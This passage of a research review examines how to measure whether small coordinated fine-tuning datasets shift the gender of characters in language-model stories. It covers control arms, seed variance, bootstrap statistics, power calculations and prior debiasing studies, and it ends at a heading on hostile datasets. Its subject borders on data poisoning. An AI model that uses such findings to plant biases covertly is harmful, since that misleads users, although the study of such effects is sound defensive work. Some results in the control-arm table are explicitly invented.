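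Milder changes in wording matter less. For *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model reworded the cues in a hiring task three times. The standard deviation of the estimated bias across wordings averaged 0.64 percentage points over nine cues, but the estimate for one cue, better Spanish, ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 points. Using identical prompts for every model prevents differences in wording from being mistaken for differences between models, but researchers need to test several wordings to show that a real difference doesn't depend on one phrase.

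Comparisons should also cover several decoding settings, because fine-tuning can change how much these settings affect measured bias. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In one of these models, adding a fairness term to supervised fine-tuning made the bias score vary more across sampling settings, which a comparison at a single setting would not have shown.

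Fine-tuning can also make a measurement invalid. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 50,000 Yelp reviews and then asked it yes-or-no questions about each reviewer's gender. After full fine-tuning it chose "Yes" for over 99% of the reviews, and after LoRA it chose "No" for 99%. Reversing the meaning of the question did not change this, so the answers reflected a tendency to produce one word and gave no information about gender. Reading the gender from a generated story avoids this problem.

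### Harmless fine-tuning also changes models

If the coordinated set is the whole fine-tuning dataset, the baseline in $\Delta_q$ is the model before fine-tuning, so $\Delta_q$ includes any effects that fine-tuning has regardless of content. These effects are one source of *baseline drift*, any change in the measured distribution that the coordinated set did not cause. Another source is an unannounced update to a deployed model.

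Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model much more toxic. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small chat models on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The share of toxic outputs rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of the six models, and in Gemma 2B it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. Someone who had added a few hostile examples to Dolly and compared the result with the untouched model would have wrongly attributed the whole increase to those examples. Hawkins and colleagues trained each model only once, so the random seed may explain part of any single change, but it is unlikely to explain large rises in five models.

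More recent work finds similar drift in measures of social bias. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train few parameters. They tested 235 of the resulting models on multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. For some questions, the correct choice is "unknown" because the text gives no basis for an answer. For example, a model might have to choose who is bad at maths after reading only that a boy and a girl stayed after class. Accuracy on such questions fell by 13 points or more in the worst-affected quarter of cases. Fine-tuning on programming exercises also lowered accuracy on these questions.

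The amount of drift depended mainly on the starting model and the fine-tuning method, while the choice between two conversation datasets had no consistent effect. A control model therefore needs the same starting model, method and settings as the model trained on the coordinated set. However, this drift was measured by multiple-choice accuracy, which is very different from the share of women among fictional engineers.

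Ding and colleagues fine-tuned models on Yelp reviews that did not reveal the writer's gender, and the models' guesses of "male" and "female" still tended to move closer to an even split. A researcher who had added a few hundred fairness examples to those reviews might have credited the examples with the improvement.

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested whether training Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with language learners' errors would make it less biased on such prompts. To separate the effect of the errors from that of the rest of the training, they trained one version on prompts with errors and another on the same prompts without them, using the same answers, order and seed. In one test, the model had to give a benefit to either a man or a woman. On error-free prompts, the original model chose the woman 61% of the time, the version trained on error-free prompts 64%, and the version trained on prompts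 with errors 66%.

The version trained on errors differed significantly from the untouched model but not from the version trained on clean prompts. About half of the increase in the preference for women also appeared after training on clean prompts. If the untouched model had been the only baseline, a reader would naturally have attributed the increase to the errors. Each version was trained with only one seed, so the design doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

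### What each control arm isolates

An *arm* of an experiment is a group of models that receive the same treatment. An experiment with five arms can tell apart most of the explanations that involve training. The table gives invented results for a coordinated set of 500 stories about female engineers.

| Arm | Women among the model's engineers |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60% |
| Neutral set: 500 stories of the same length with no people in them | 64% |
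| Balanced set: 500 stories about engineers, half women and half men | 61% |
| Coordinated set: 500 stories about female engineers | 75% |
| Reversed set: 500 stories about male engineers | 52% |

The share rose by 15 points, from 60% to 75%, after training on the coordinated set. It also rose by 4 points after training on the neutral set, which doesn't mention engineers, so 11 of the 15 points can be attributed to the coordinated set's content.

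The balanced set is a *control set*, matched to the coordinated set in size, style and topic but without its demographic skew. (The PALMS experiments on GPT-3, described in the next section, also used a control set.) The share was 14 points higher after training on the coordinated set than after training on the balanced set. This difference isolates the effect of the characters' gender, because the jobs and plots are the same in both sets.

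The figures of 11 and 14 points measure different things, because training on a balanced set also changes what the model writes. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned models to translate from Turkish, whose pronouns have no gender, training examples with balanced genders led to balanced English translations, and stereotyped examples led to heavily stereotyped ones. A model that describes most engineers as women before fine-tuning, as Gemini 2.5 did, might describe far fewer as women after training on a balanced set. Comparison with the balanced set would then greatly overstate how far the coordinated set had moved the model from its starting point, so the neutral set is the better baseline for measuring that change.

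The reversed set, 500 stories about male engineers, tests whether the characters' gender causes the effect. If this set also raised the share of women, the cause would have to be something the two sets have in common, such as their plots or style. In the invented results, it lowers the share to 52%, so the effect depends on the characters' gender.

The easiest way to match the sets is to write each story once and then change the names and pronouns, so that the sets share the same plots, lengths and order. The names should vary widely, or the experiment may mostly measure how often the model repeats a particular name.

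### How much does the seed matter?

No published study appears to have measured how much the share of women varies between training runs on the same data. Evidence from other tasks is mixed.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six random seeds from the same starting weights. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the six runs, although the usual 95% interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. They also varied how strongly the model compresses audio, which they expected to matter. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in their main measure of ethnic disparity, and compression for 8.3%. Compression mattered more for gender and age, and a larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's influence on most measures.

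When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval for a single run became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. Measuring accuracy on speech similar to the training data did not reveal the differences between runs either. The six runs had error rates within 0.04 points of one another on that speech, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection.

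*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a much smaller seed effect. It measures bias from a model's internal activity. After fine-tuning on two datasets, the average scores differed by 0.38, while the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.013 for one dataset and 0.024 for the other. A single run of each would have been enough to tell them apart. But the two datasets were opposite extremes, and internal activity may vary less between seeds than the characters a model writes about.

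Standard language tests fall in between. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports accuracy on these tests across five seeds. The least stable task had a variance of 18.2, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

Sampling repeatedly from one trained model does not measure how much the results would vary if the model were trained again. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the ratio between outcomes for Black and White users varied very little across three sampling seeds, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.015 for two models. Training those two models again could still produce different ratios.

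Many training runs of one model also can't show that a dataset would affect another model the same way. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a choice is framed. They swapped the fine-tuning datasets of two models and trained every combination with three seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Those datasets were not designed to push any bias, so a coordinated dataset might have a more consistent effect, but testing it on at least two starting models would be sensible.

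### The MultiBERTs experiment

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of seeds and gender bias, but it uses BERT, an old model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words and does not write stories. The researchers pretrained it 25 times with the same data and settings but different seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the text.

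To measure gender bias, they trained five small programs on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested these programs on the Winogender sentences, which cover 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the gender lean of a program's answers and the occupation's gender makeup in the United States. A score of 0 means the two are unrelated.

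The models were about equally accurate, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but their bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported almost no gender bias or a great deal. Some of the spread came from training the small programs, so Sellam and colleagues trained 25 programs on each of several models. The average bias correlation was still 0.368 for the model with seed 0 and 0.571 for the model with seed 1.

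They then tested *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds copies of training text with gendered words swapped, in this case pronouns. They trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on the augmented text. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the method had no effect), and accuracy hardly changed.

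The drop in correlation is smaller than the 0.203 gap between seeds 0 and 1. If Sellam and colleagues had trained one ordinary model and one unrelated augmented model, the difference between seeds could have hidden the effect or made it appear reversed. They could detect it because they compared each of the 25 models with its own earlier version, and the correlation fell for most of them.

The experiment had no control in which the original models trained for 50,000 more steps on ordinary text, so further training of any kind may explain part of the drop. That part is probably small because each model had already trained for two million steps, but the experiment didn't test this.

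In a second comparison, Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 new models on augmented text from the start. These models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that received the augmented text only at the end. Whether this difference of 0.064 appears to be more than chance depends on which sources of randomness the calculation includes.

| Randomness included | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
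| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The figure of 0.005 supports a claim about these 60 occupations, but a claim about occupations in general has to allow for the chance that another 60 would have given a different result.

### The Multi-Bootstrap, step by step

Sellam and colleagues calculated these p-values with the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the results already collected. It works as follows for a fine-tuning experiment with a coordinated arm and a control arm.

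1. Make a table for each arm, with a row for each occupation, a column for each seed, and the share of women in each cell.
2. Draw a new list of occupations at random from the original list, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The new list has the same length as the original.
3. Draw a new list of seeds in the same way.
4. In each arm, average the cells for the drawn occupations and seeds, counting repeats. Subtract the control arm's average from the coordinated arm's.
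5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval, and the fraction with the wrong sign is the p-value for a shift in the expected direction.

In a paired design, both arms use the same list of drawn seeds. In an unpaired design, step 3 draws a separate list for each arm, but the occupations stay the same. Without step 2, the procedure includes only the randomness from seeds, as in the first row of the table above.

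Pairing helped with BERT because each augmented model still behaved much like the model it started from. In most fine-tuning experiments, every run starts from the same model, and the seed controls little more than the order of the examples and the initial values of the LoRA matrices. Sharing a seed may therefore do little to make the results of two runs on different data more alike. Pairing is most likely to help if the stories in the two datasets are matched position by position, and the correlation between the paired results would show whether it did.

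The Multi-Bootstrap can be badly overconfident when there are few seeds. In the earlier invented example, three seeds gave shifts of 11, 4 and 15 points. Every redraw of those three numbers has a mean of at least 4, so redrawing seeds alone would give a p-value of zero. A standard t-interval, which allows for the small sample, runs from about -4 to 24 points and so includes zero.

A permutation test is a safer check. It shuffles the arm labels and counts how often a random split of the runs produces a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs in each of two arms, there are only 20 ways to split them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Three unpaired runs per arm can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the dataset's effect. With four runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so the test can reach the threshold.

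### How many stories and how many runs?

Suppose that an experiment should be able to tell 60% women from 65%. By convention, it should have a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If sampling noise were the only problem, the number of stories per arm would be

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4675}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}470$$

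where $p_1$ is 0.60, $p_2$ is 0.65, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This is about twice the 770 stories that give a 5-point margin of error, because an experiment with that margin would miss a true 5-point shift about half the time.

Now suppose that the share of women also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 percentage points. This is an assumption, though it is close to the spread on the least stable language test above. With $m$ stories from each run, the number of runs per arm in an unpaired design is

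$$R = \frac{7.84\,\left[2\sigma^2 + \dfrac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{m}\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Stories per run | Runs per arm | Stories per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 500 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 18,000 |
| Unlimited | 16 | Unlimited |

More stories reduce only the second term in the brackets, so no number of stories brings the requirement below about 16 runs. An exact calculation for small samples adds about one run. Going from 100 to 500 stories per run reduces the requirement by 12 runs per arm, while going from 500 to 1,000 reduces it by only one.

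The number of runs needed per arm depends heavily on $\sigma$. About four would be enough if $\sigma$ were 2 points, but 63 would be needed if it were 10. With $\sigma$ at 5 points and only one run per arm, seeds alone would often produce gaps of up to about 14 points between two models.

The practical solution is to train the control arm first and estimate $\sigma$ from it. Ginjala and colleagues warn that their estimates of the number of seeds needed, based on six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude. A 95% interval for $\sigma$ from six runs extends from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, and the number of seeds needed grows with the square of $\sigma$, so it would be wise to plan for a value above the estimate.

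### Testing many occupations at once

The audit by Chen and colleagues covers 106 occupations. If each were tested at a 5% threshold, about five would appear to change even if the dataset had no effect. A report that mentions only those occupations could look convincing.

The strictest common way to limit false alarms across many tests is the *Bonferroni correction*, which Taraghi and colleagues used when comparing fine-tuning methods. It divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 106 occupations would need a p-value below 0.0005. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real shifts.

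Ginjala and colleagues used the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below a chosen level, such as 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with a threshold of $0.05 \times k/N$, where $N$ is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one at or below its threshold counts as a finding. Suppose ten occupations have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.045 and four above 0.1. Six of them count as shifts without a correction, two with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini-Hochberg.

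Neither correction makes up for having too few training runs. If one run happens to produce a model that uses more female names, the share of women may rise in every occupation at once, and 106 small p-values from that pair of models would all result from the same chance difference. Each occupation's p-value has to be calculated from the variation between runs.

It also helps to choose one main outcome before seeing any results, such as the average shift across the occupations in the training stories. The corrections then apply only to the secondary results for single jobs. Ginjala and colleagues chose their main measure and the rule for keeping it in advance.

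### A minimum design

In a convincing experiment, researchers would first fix the occupations, prompts, decoding settings, labelling method and main outcome in writing. They would then measure the original model and fine-tune it in six arms. One arm would use the neutral set, and the other five would each use 500 stories with the same jobs and plots, of which 0, 125, 250, 375 or 500 are about women.

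These five arms form a *dose series*, in which only the strength of the push varies. The balanced and reversed sets are two of the doses. If the arms differed only by chance, the share of women would have a 1 in 120 chance of rising at every step from 0 to 500. A dose series can also reveal a threshold or a plateau, which two arms can't. Every dataset in this series is the same size, so finding the smallest set that works would take a second series with different numbers of stories.

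The test prompts must not appear in the training set. If every training example answers "Write a short story about an engineer", a shift on that exact request could be mostly memorisation. The test should include new wordings and other formats, such as a film scene or a profile of a user. It should also include occupations that the stories never mention. Results for those occupations should be reported separately, because a shift there would mean that the effect had spread. Marcuzzi and colleagues avoided overlap between training and test data by removing every training item that contained a gender word or one of the 40 WinoBias occupations, which was 31% of the data.

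The number of runs should be based on the pilot estimate of $\sigma$. If that estimate is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two arms takes at least 16 runs per arm, or 96 in total. With 15 occupations and 100 stories for each, each run's average would be based on 1,500 stories and have a sampling error of only about 1.3 points. The trained models would write 144,000 short stories in all. People would label a random sample from every arm without knowing which arm each story came from, and the published results would include the counts of female, male and ungendered characters for each run.

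This is a lot of training for one question, but it seems feasible. Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned 360 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on shared university computers.

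## Can a small curated dataset change a model's gender associations?

The closest tests of a shift that needs no trigger in the prompt come from researchers trying to reduce bias. They fine-tune a model on a small dataset written or edited for that purpose, then test it on ordinary prompts. In the most relevant recent experiment, fine-tuning greatly changed how chat models answered direct questions about gender but barely changed who appeared in their stories.

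### Direct answers change, but stories hardly do

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models from 2024 with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their US dataset had 1,400 examples, 100 for each of 14 occupations. Half the examples for every occupation were about women in one version, while the share of women matched labour statistics in another. A similar UK dataset had 2,500 examples covering 25 occupations.

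They then tested each model with a direct question, "What is the gender of the [occupation]?", in 100 different wordings per occupation. They also used an open occupation prompt, which asked for a short story about a day in the life of someone in that job. Another language model labelled the characters in the stories.

The main measure is the average distance from the target. With two genders it reduces to

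$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left|\,p_q - t_q\,\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of occupations, $p_q$ is the share of women the model produces for occupation $q$, and $t_q$ is the target share. The table shows the error before and after supervised fine-tuning on the evenly split US dataset, where every target is 50%.

| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31 → 5 points | 38 → 37 points |
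| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30 → 8 points | 32 → 31 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 → 5 points | 38 → 37 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 → 9 points | 33 → 34 points |

An error of 5 points is close to the best possible score, because even a perfectly balanced model would miss 50% by about 4 points on average in samples of 100. So 1,400 examples almost completely removed the imbalance from the two largest models' direct answers, but their stories stayed about as imbalanced as before.

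Jiang and colleagues suggest that associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer text. Alternatively, the training may have been too weak to change stories in any respect. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.000001, and rates at least ten times higher are common. A one-word answer also concentrates the training signal on the word that states the gender, whereas a story spreads it over several hundred words.

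Their results for mood give some support to both explanations. They built another dataset that split answers evenly between positive, negative and neutral moods. Ordinary fine-tuning on it also left the stories almost unchanged, which suggests weak training. Their second method places a special token before each answer and trains the model to choose among these tokens at the target rates. It reduced the mood error in Qwen2.5 1.5B's stories from 0.30 to 0.13 but barely changed the gender error. Gender therefore seems harder to shift than mood, at least with this method.

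The paper also doesn't make clear whether the models in the story test were trained on stories or only on short answers. It mentions training data for both tasks, but presents the story test as a check on whether the change persists in open-ended writing. If the models were trained on 1,400 stories and their stories still didn't change, that would be much stronger evidence of resistance than if training on one-word answers didn't carry over to stories.

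Training on realistic data sometimes made the answers less realistic. After fine-tuning on the version that matched US labour statistics, Qwen2.5 7B's error on direct questions rose from 13 to 25 points. In one comparison, the model's share of women among software developers fell from 8% to 2%, although the real share is 21%. The cause is unclear.

Jiang and colleagues used DPO, a form of preference training, on pairs in which the preferred answer was female about half the time. Afterwards, all four models always answered the direct question with the same gender for a given occupation, an error of 50 points. They conclude that DPO pushes a model towards one best answer. But when preferences are evenly split, the DPO objective favours keeping the relative probabilities the model started with, so the collapse could come from a detail of the set-up. Without a replication, the result is weak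 evidence of what a coordinated set of preference pairs would do.

Jiang and colleagues tested race only in direct answers because they considered it inappropriate to bring race into the stories. With five racial groups and equal targets, the largest possible error is 0.32, which a model reaches by always naming the same group. Qwen2.5 7B started at 0.319, so it named a single group almost every time. Fine-tuning on 1,400 examples lowered the error to 0.123, which is a large change but does not show how often a story's characters would belong to each group.

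The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the test answers, so they don't include variation between training seeds. Seed variation is very unlikely to explain drops of 18 to 31 points in four models, but it could hide a real shift of a few points in the stories. The evenly split dataset also pushes some jobs toward men and others toward women, which makes it a weaker test than 1,400 examples that all push the same way.

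### Eighty texts and GPT-3

The idea that a tiny dataset can change a large model's behaviour became well known in 2021. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI describe their method in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They wrote down the behaviour they wanted, such as opposing harmful stereotypes, on eight sensitive topics and hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions accordingly. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted the weak points of GPT-3, a leading model at the time.

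They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on these 80 texts. To test whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they also fine-tuned each size on a control set of 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched in length but not in subject.

The curated texts clearly changed how the models answered sensitive questions. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored how well it matched the desired behaviour, from 1 to 5. For the largest model, the average rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse. Ratings improved more in larger models. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the training questions. The control set also reduced toxic language, but by less than the curated texts did.

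The evidence on gender is much weaker. Solaiman and Dennison gave the models openings such as "She was very" and "People would describe him as", collected 800 continuations of each, and reported the top descriptive word for women and for men. These were the words for women:

| Model size | Original model | After the 80 curated texts | After the control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | Mom | Lady | Lady |
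| 13 billion | (a slur) | Lady | Petite |
| 6.7 billion | Bubbly | Bubbly | Beauty |
| 2.7 billion | Lady | Independent | Sultry |
| 1.3 billion | Actress | Tomboy | Vivacious |
| 760 million | Breasts | Petite | Amazing |
| 350 million | Dress | Beauty | Beauty |
| 125 million | Lady | Girl | Woke |

Much of the apparent improvement may come from fine-tuning on almost any careful prose, because the control set had similar effects. The top word for women changed in seven of the eight models after training on the curated texts and in all eight after training on the control set. In the largest model, both datasets produced "Lady". The results for men are similar. "Gentleman" was the top word in three of the original models and in six after training on either dataset. Words such as "Independent" do fit the paper's description of the change as a move from motherhood and anatomy towards personality.

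A single top word is also a very noisy measure, because a small change in frequency can put a different word first. The tables give no counts, so we can't tell whether "Mom" fell sharply or just dropped to second place. Larger models show a larger effect in the ratings and toxicity scores, but not clearly in these words.

A dataset that discourages one association does not determine what will replace it, and some of the new words introduced new problems. Solaiman and Dennison describe "Tomboy" as a new bias towards masculinity. In the largest model, the top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", and the top word for men changed from "Hero" to "Computer".

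These prompts supply the pronoun, so they measure how a model describes women and men, not how often it chooses each. Descriptions and frequency can change separately. Gadhia and colleagues also asked Olmo 3 for stories about workers whose gender the prompt stated, and used a classifier to rate how favourably each story portrayed its main character. The base model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations. Post-training made portrayals of both less favourable, but the drop was smaller for women. The share of women could not change because the prompts fixed it. A version of PALMS for occupation prompts would have to leave the gender open and count the characters of each gender.

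### Ten sentences and BERT

*Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (Thakur, Jain and colleagues, 2023) makes the bolder claim that ten edited examples significantly reduce a model's tendency to favour either gender. This result is also old, since the model is BERT, the word-filling model from the MultiBERTs experiment.

They searched WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for passages in which BERT was much more confident about a word of one gender than about its counterpart. They then replaced the gendered words with balanced phrases, such as "he or she" for "he", and trained BERT to predict the new words. They made 30 passes through as few as ten passages, at a learning rate 20 to 50 times higher than BERT's developers had recommended for fine-tuning.

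They evaluated the result with two benchmarks that are still common in research on bias. *StereoSet* offers a model a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless way to complete a text. It produces two main scores:

- The *stereotype score* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical option to the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal is 50.
- The *language-modelling score* is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. The ideal is 100.

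The second score matters because a model that chose at random would have a perfect stereotype score. StereoSet combines the two as

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\ 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

where SS is the stereotype score and LMS is the language-modelling score. A fluent, unbiased model scores 100, and a model that always prefers the stereotype scores 0. *CrowS-Pairs* uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and reports how often the model finds the stereotypical one more probable. Again the ideal is 50.

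The paper reports two different versions of the same kind of experiment, one in its main results and one in an appendix that gives means and standard deviations (SD) over three runs.

| Examples | Stereotype score, main results | Language-modelling score, main results | Stereotype score, appendix | Language-modelling score, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 84.2 | not given | not given |
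| 10 | 59.4 | 80.3 | 59.3 (SD 0.7) | 84.6 (SD 2.1) |
| 100 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 59.4 (SD 1.7) | 83.4 (SD 3.2) |

In the main results, ten examples brought the stereotype score 0.8 points closer to 50, which is about 8% of the original distance. A hundred examples removed about 22% of it. The language-modelling score fell by 3.9 and 5.5 points. Under the formula above, the combined score goes from 66.9 to 65.2 with ten examples and 66.0 with 100, so the model became slightly worse overall. (The paper prints combined scores of 70.3, 70.4 and 69.9, which do not show a clear gain either.)

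The data do not support the word "significantly" for the ten-example result. The appendix figures give an average drop of 0.9 points with ten examples. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 2.8-point drop to a 0.9-point rise. The interval for 100 examples is wider, and the appendix shows no extra benefit from using more examples. Ten randomly chosen passages gave an average of 60.6, slightly worse than the original model. Careful selection may help, but the difference between random and selected passages could also be due to chance.

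Fine-tuning on sentences from StereoSet gave somewhat lower scores, 58.7 with ten examples and 58.1 with 100. Part of that improvement could come from training on text very similar to the test. Another of the paper's methods, which replaced "he" and "she" with "they", slightly raised the stereotype score on WikiText-2, to 60.8 with 100 passages.

More recent work has tried to reduce bias without making the model less fluent. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) build on counterfactual data augmentation, but argue that simply swapping gendered words produces unnatural sentences and that training on them damages the model. They therefore had Llama 3 8B rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the rewrites whose meaning was most uncertain to the model they planned to train.

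They tested this on five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and report less bias than with ordinary swapping and no loss of fluency. They also found a smaller bias towards male words in the next-word probabilities. This extends the older work to a model that writes text. But the main measures are still StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which provide the options in advance, so a model could improve on them without any change in the gender of the people in its stories.

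### Swapping pronouns in pretraining data

Experiments that edit pretraining data give better evidence about causes, because the researchers can retrain a model on the same text with only the pronouns changed. Biderman and colleagues did this in 2023, swapping masculine and feminine pronouns late in pretraining. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe that work in *Rewriting History* and turn the approach into a general procedure. Applied to gender, it has three stages:

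1. Select test items on which the model shows the bias at a particular point in training. They used WinoBias sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not.
2. Match those items to documents in the stretch of training data just before that point. They looked for documents that mentioned the same occupations.
3. Modify the documents, here by changing the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. Then go back to the model saved before that stretch and retrain it on the edited data, with everything else in the same order.

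They tried this on OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. They rewrote the training data for steps 5,500 to 6,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model and steps 2,000 to 2,150 of the 7-billion-parameter model, and repeated each run three times. The accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences narrowed at both sizes, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs. The smaller model began with more bias and changed more.

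The researchers picked sentences on which the model had just shown bias, so some of the gap would probably shrink by chance in any retrained model. To account for this, they also retrained the model on the original, unedited data.

Repeating those control runs with the same starting point, documents and order also produced different models. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to small differences in how the work is split across many processors. In a separate experiment on factual knowledge, accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across three identical runs of the larger model. The researchers had chosen questions the model had only just learned to answer, so accuracy on them may be unusually unstable. Still, the result shows that using the same seed does not always produce the same outcome.

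These experiments show that pronouns near occupations in the training text help cause gender bias, but not that a small dataset can do it. The procedure edits every document that mentions a target occupation and contains a stereotypical pronoun, and the training data between two saved models can contain several million documents. In the experiments on removing facts, a similar search for pairs of terms matched between 0.5% and 4.7% of documents, and even 0.5% of a million documents is 5,000. The edits also came very early in pretraining, when a model's associations may be much easier to change than in a finished chat model. The test was again a coreference test, which supplies the pronoun rather than having the model choose one.

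### Does fine-tuning data or pretraining matter more?

A small coordinated dataset is unlikely to change a model's stories if associations from pretraining are hard to override. Researchers disagree about whether they are, partly because their studies have measured different things.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, by Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), makes the best-known case that fine-tuning data matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon correctly if the original biography used "he" rather than "she".

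They then altered the model before fine-tuning to test whether associations from pretraining caused the gaps. Weakening the link between pronouns and occupations in the pretrained model barely changed the gaps. Models fine-tuned from random weights, with no pretraining, had almost the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93. This is strong evidence that the biographies alone were enough to produce the disparities.

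A statistical analysis was consistent with this. A 10% increase in the share of women's biographies for an occupation corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the classifier's relative accuracy for women. Removing a pronoun association as large as the one for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%.

The share of women in an occupation predicted the bias, but when Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies in each occupation by removing some from the more common gender, the gaps stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 before and after. Their explanation is that removing biographies doesn't change the content of the rest. If women's biographies still describe surgical work differently from men's, the classifier can still learn from the difference.

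In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data did little to fix such errors, probably because the model had already learned from the web how people use these terms. The same removal did work on a model with no pretraining, so the fine-tuning data had created the bias in that model.

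These results concern classifiers with large training sets. A coordinated fine-tuning dataset adds new text that contradicts the old association, which is a stronger intervention than deleting examples. Writing a story also gives the model far more freedom than choosing among 28 occupations, so what it learned in pretraining can have more influence on the output.

Later studies of generative models found a larger role for pretraining, though the findings are mixed. Itzhak and colleagues swapped fine-tuning datasets between two models and found that pretraining affected cognitive biases more than fine-tuning did. Gadhia and colleagues summarise two further studies from 2026. Thaler and colleagues traced links between gender and occupation from the pretraining text of the first OLMo model into its output. The base model exaggerated the biases in the text, and instruction tuning reduced some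 disparities but left the occupational stereotypes in place. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in the values that models express during post-training.

Fine-tuning seems able to raise or lower the share of women across many jobs more easily than it can change how the jobs rank by that share. This distinction makes the findings easier to reconcile. Post-training substantially raised the overall share of women among Olmo 3's characters, but across all the stages the odds of a female character were about 32 times as high for a nurse as for an engineer.

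A coordinated dataset about engineers would have the harder task of moving one occupation relative to the rest. Its advantage is that every example would be about the same job and push in the same direction, whereas Olmo 3's post-training data covers many subjects, including mathematics and coding. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that about 100 examples per occupation can be enough to override an association in short, direct answers. We don't yet know whether the same number of complete stories could do so in fiction, but training on such stories at several learning rates would test this with fairly little compute.

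## Can a small hostile dataset make a model's output more biased?

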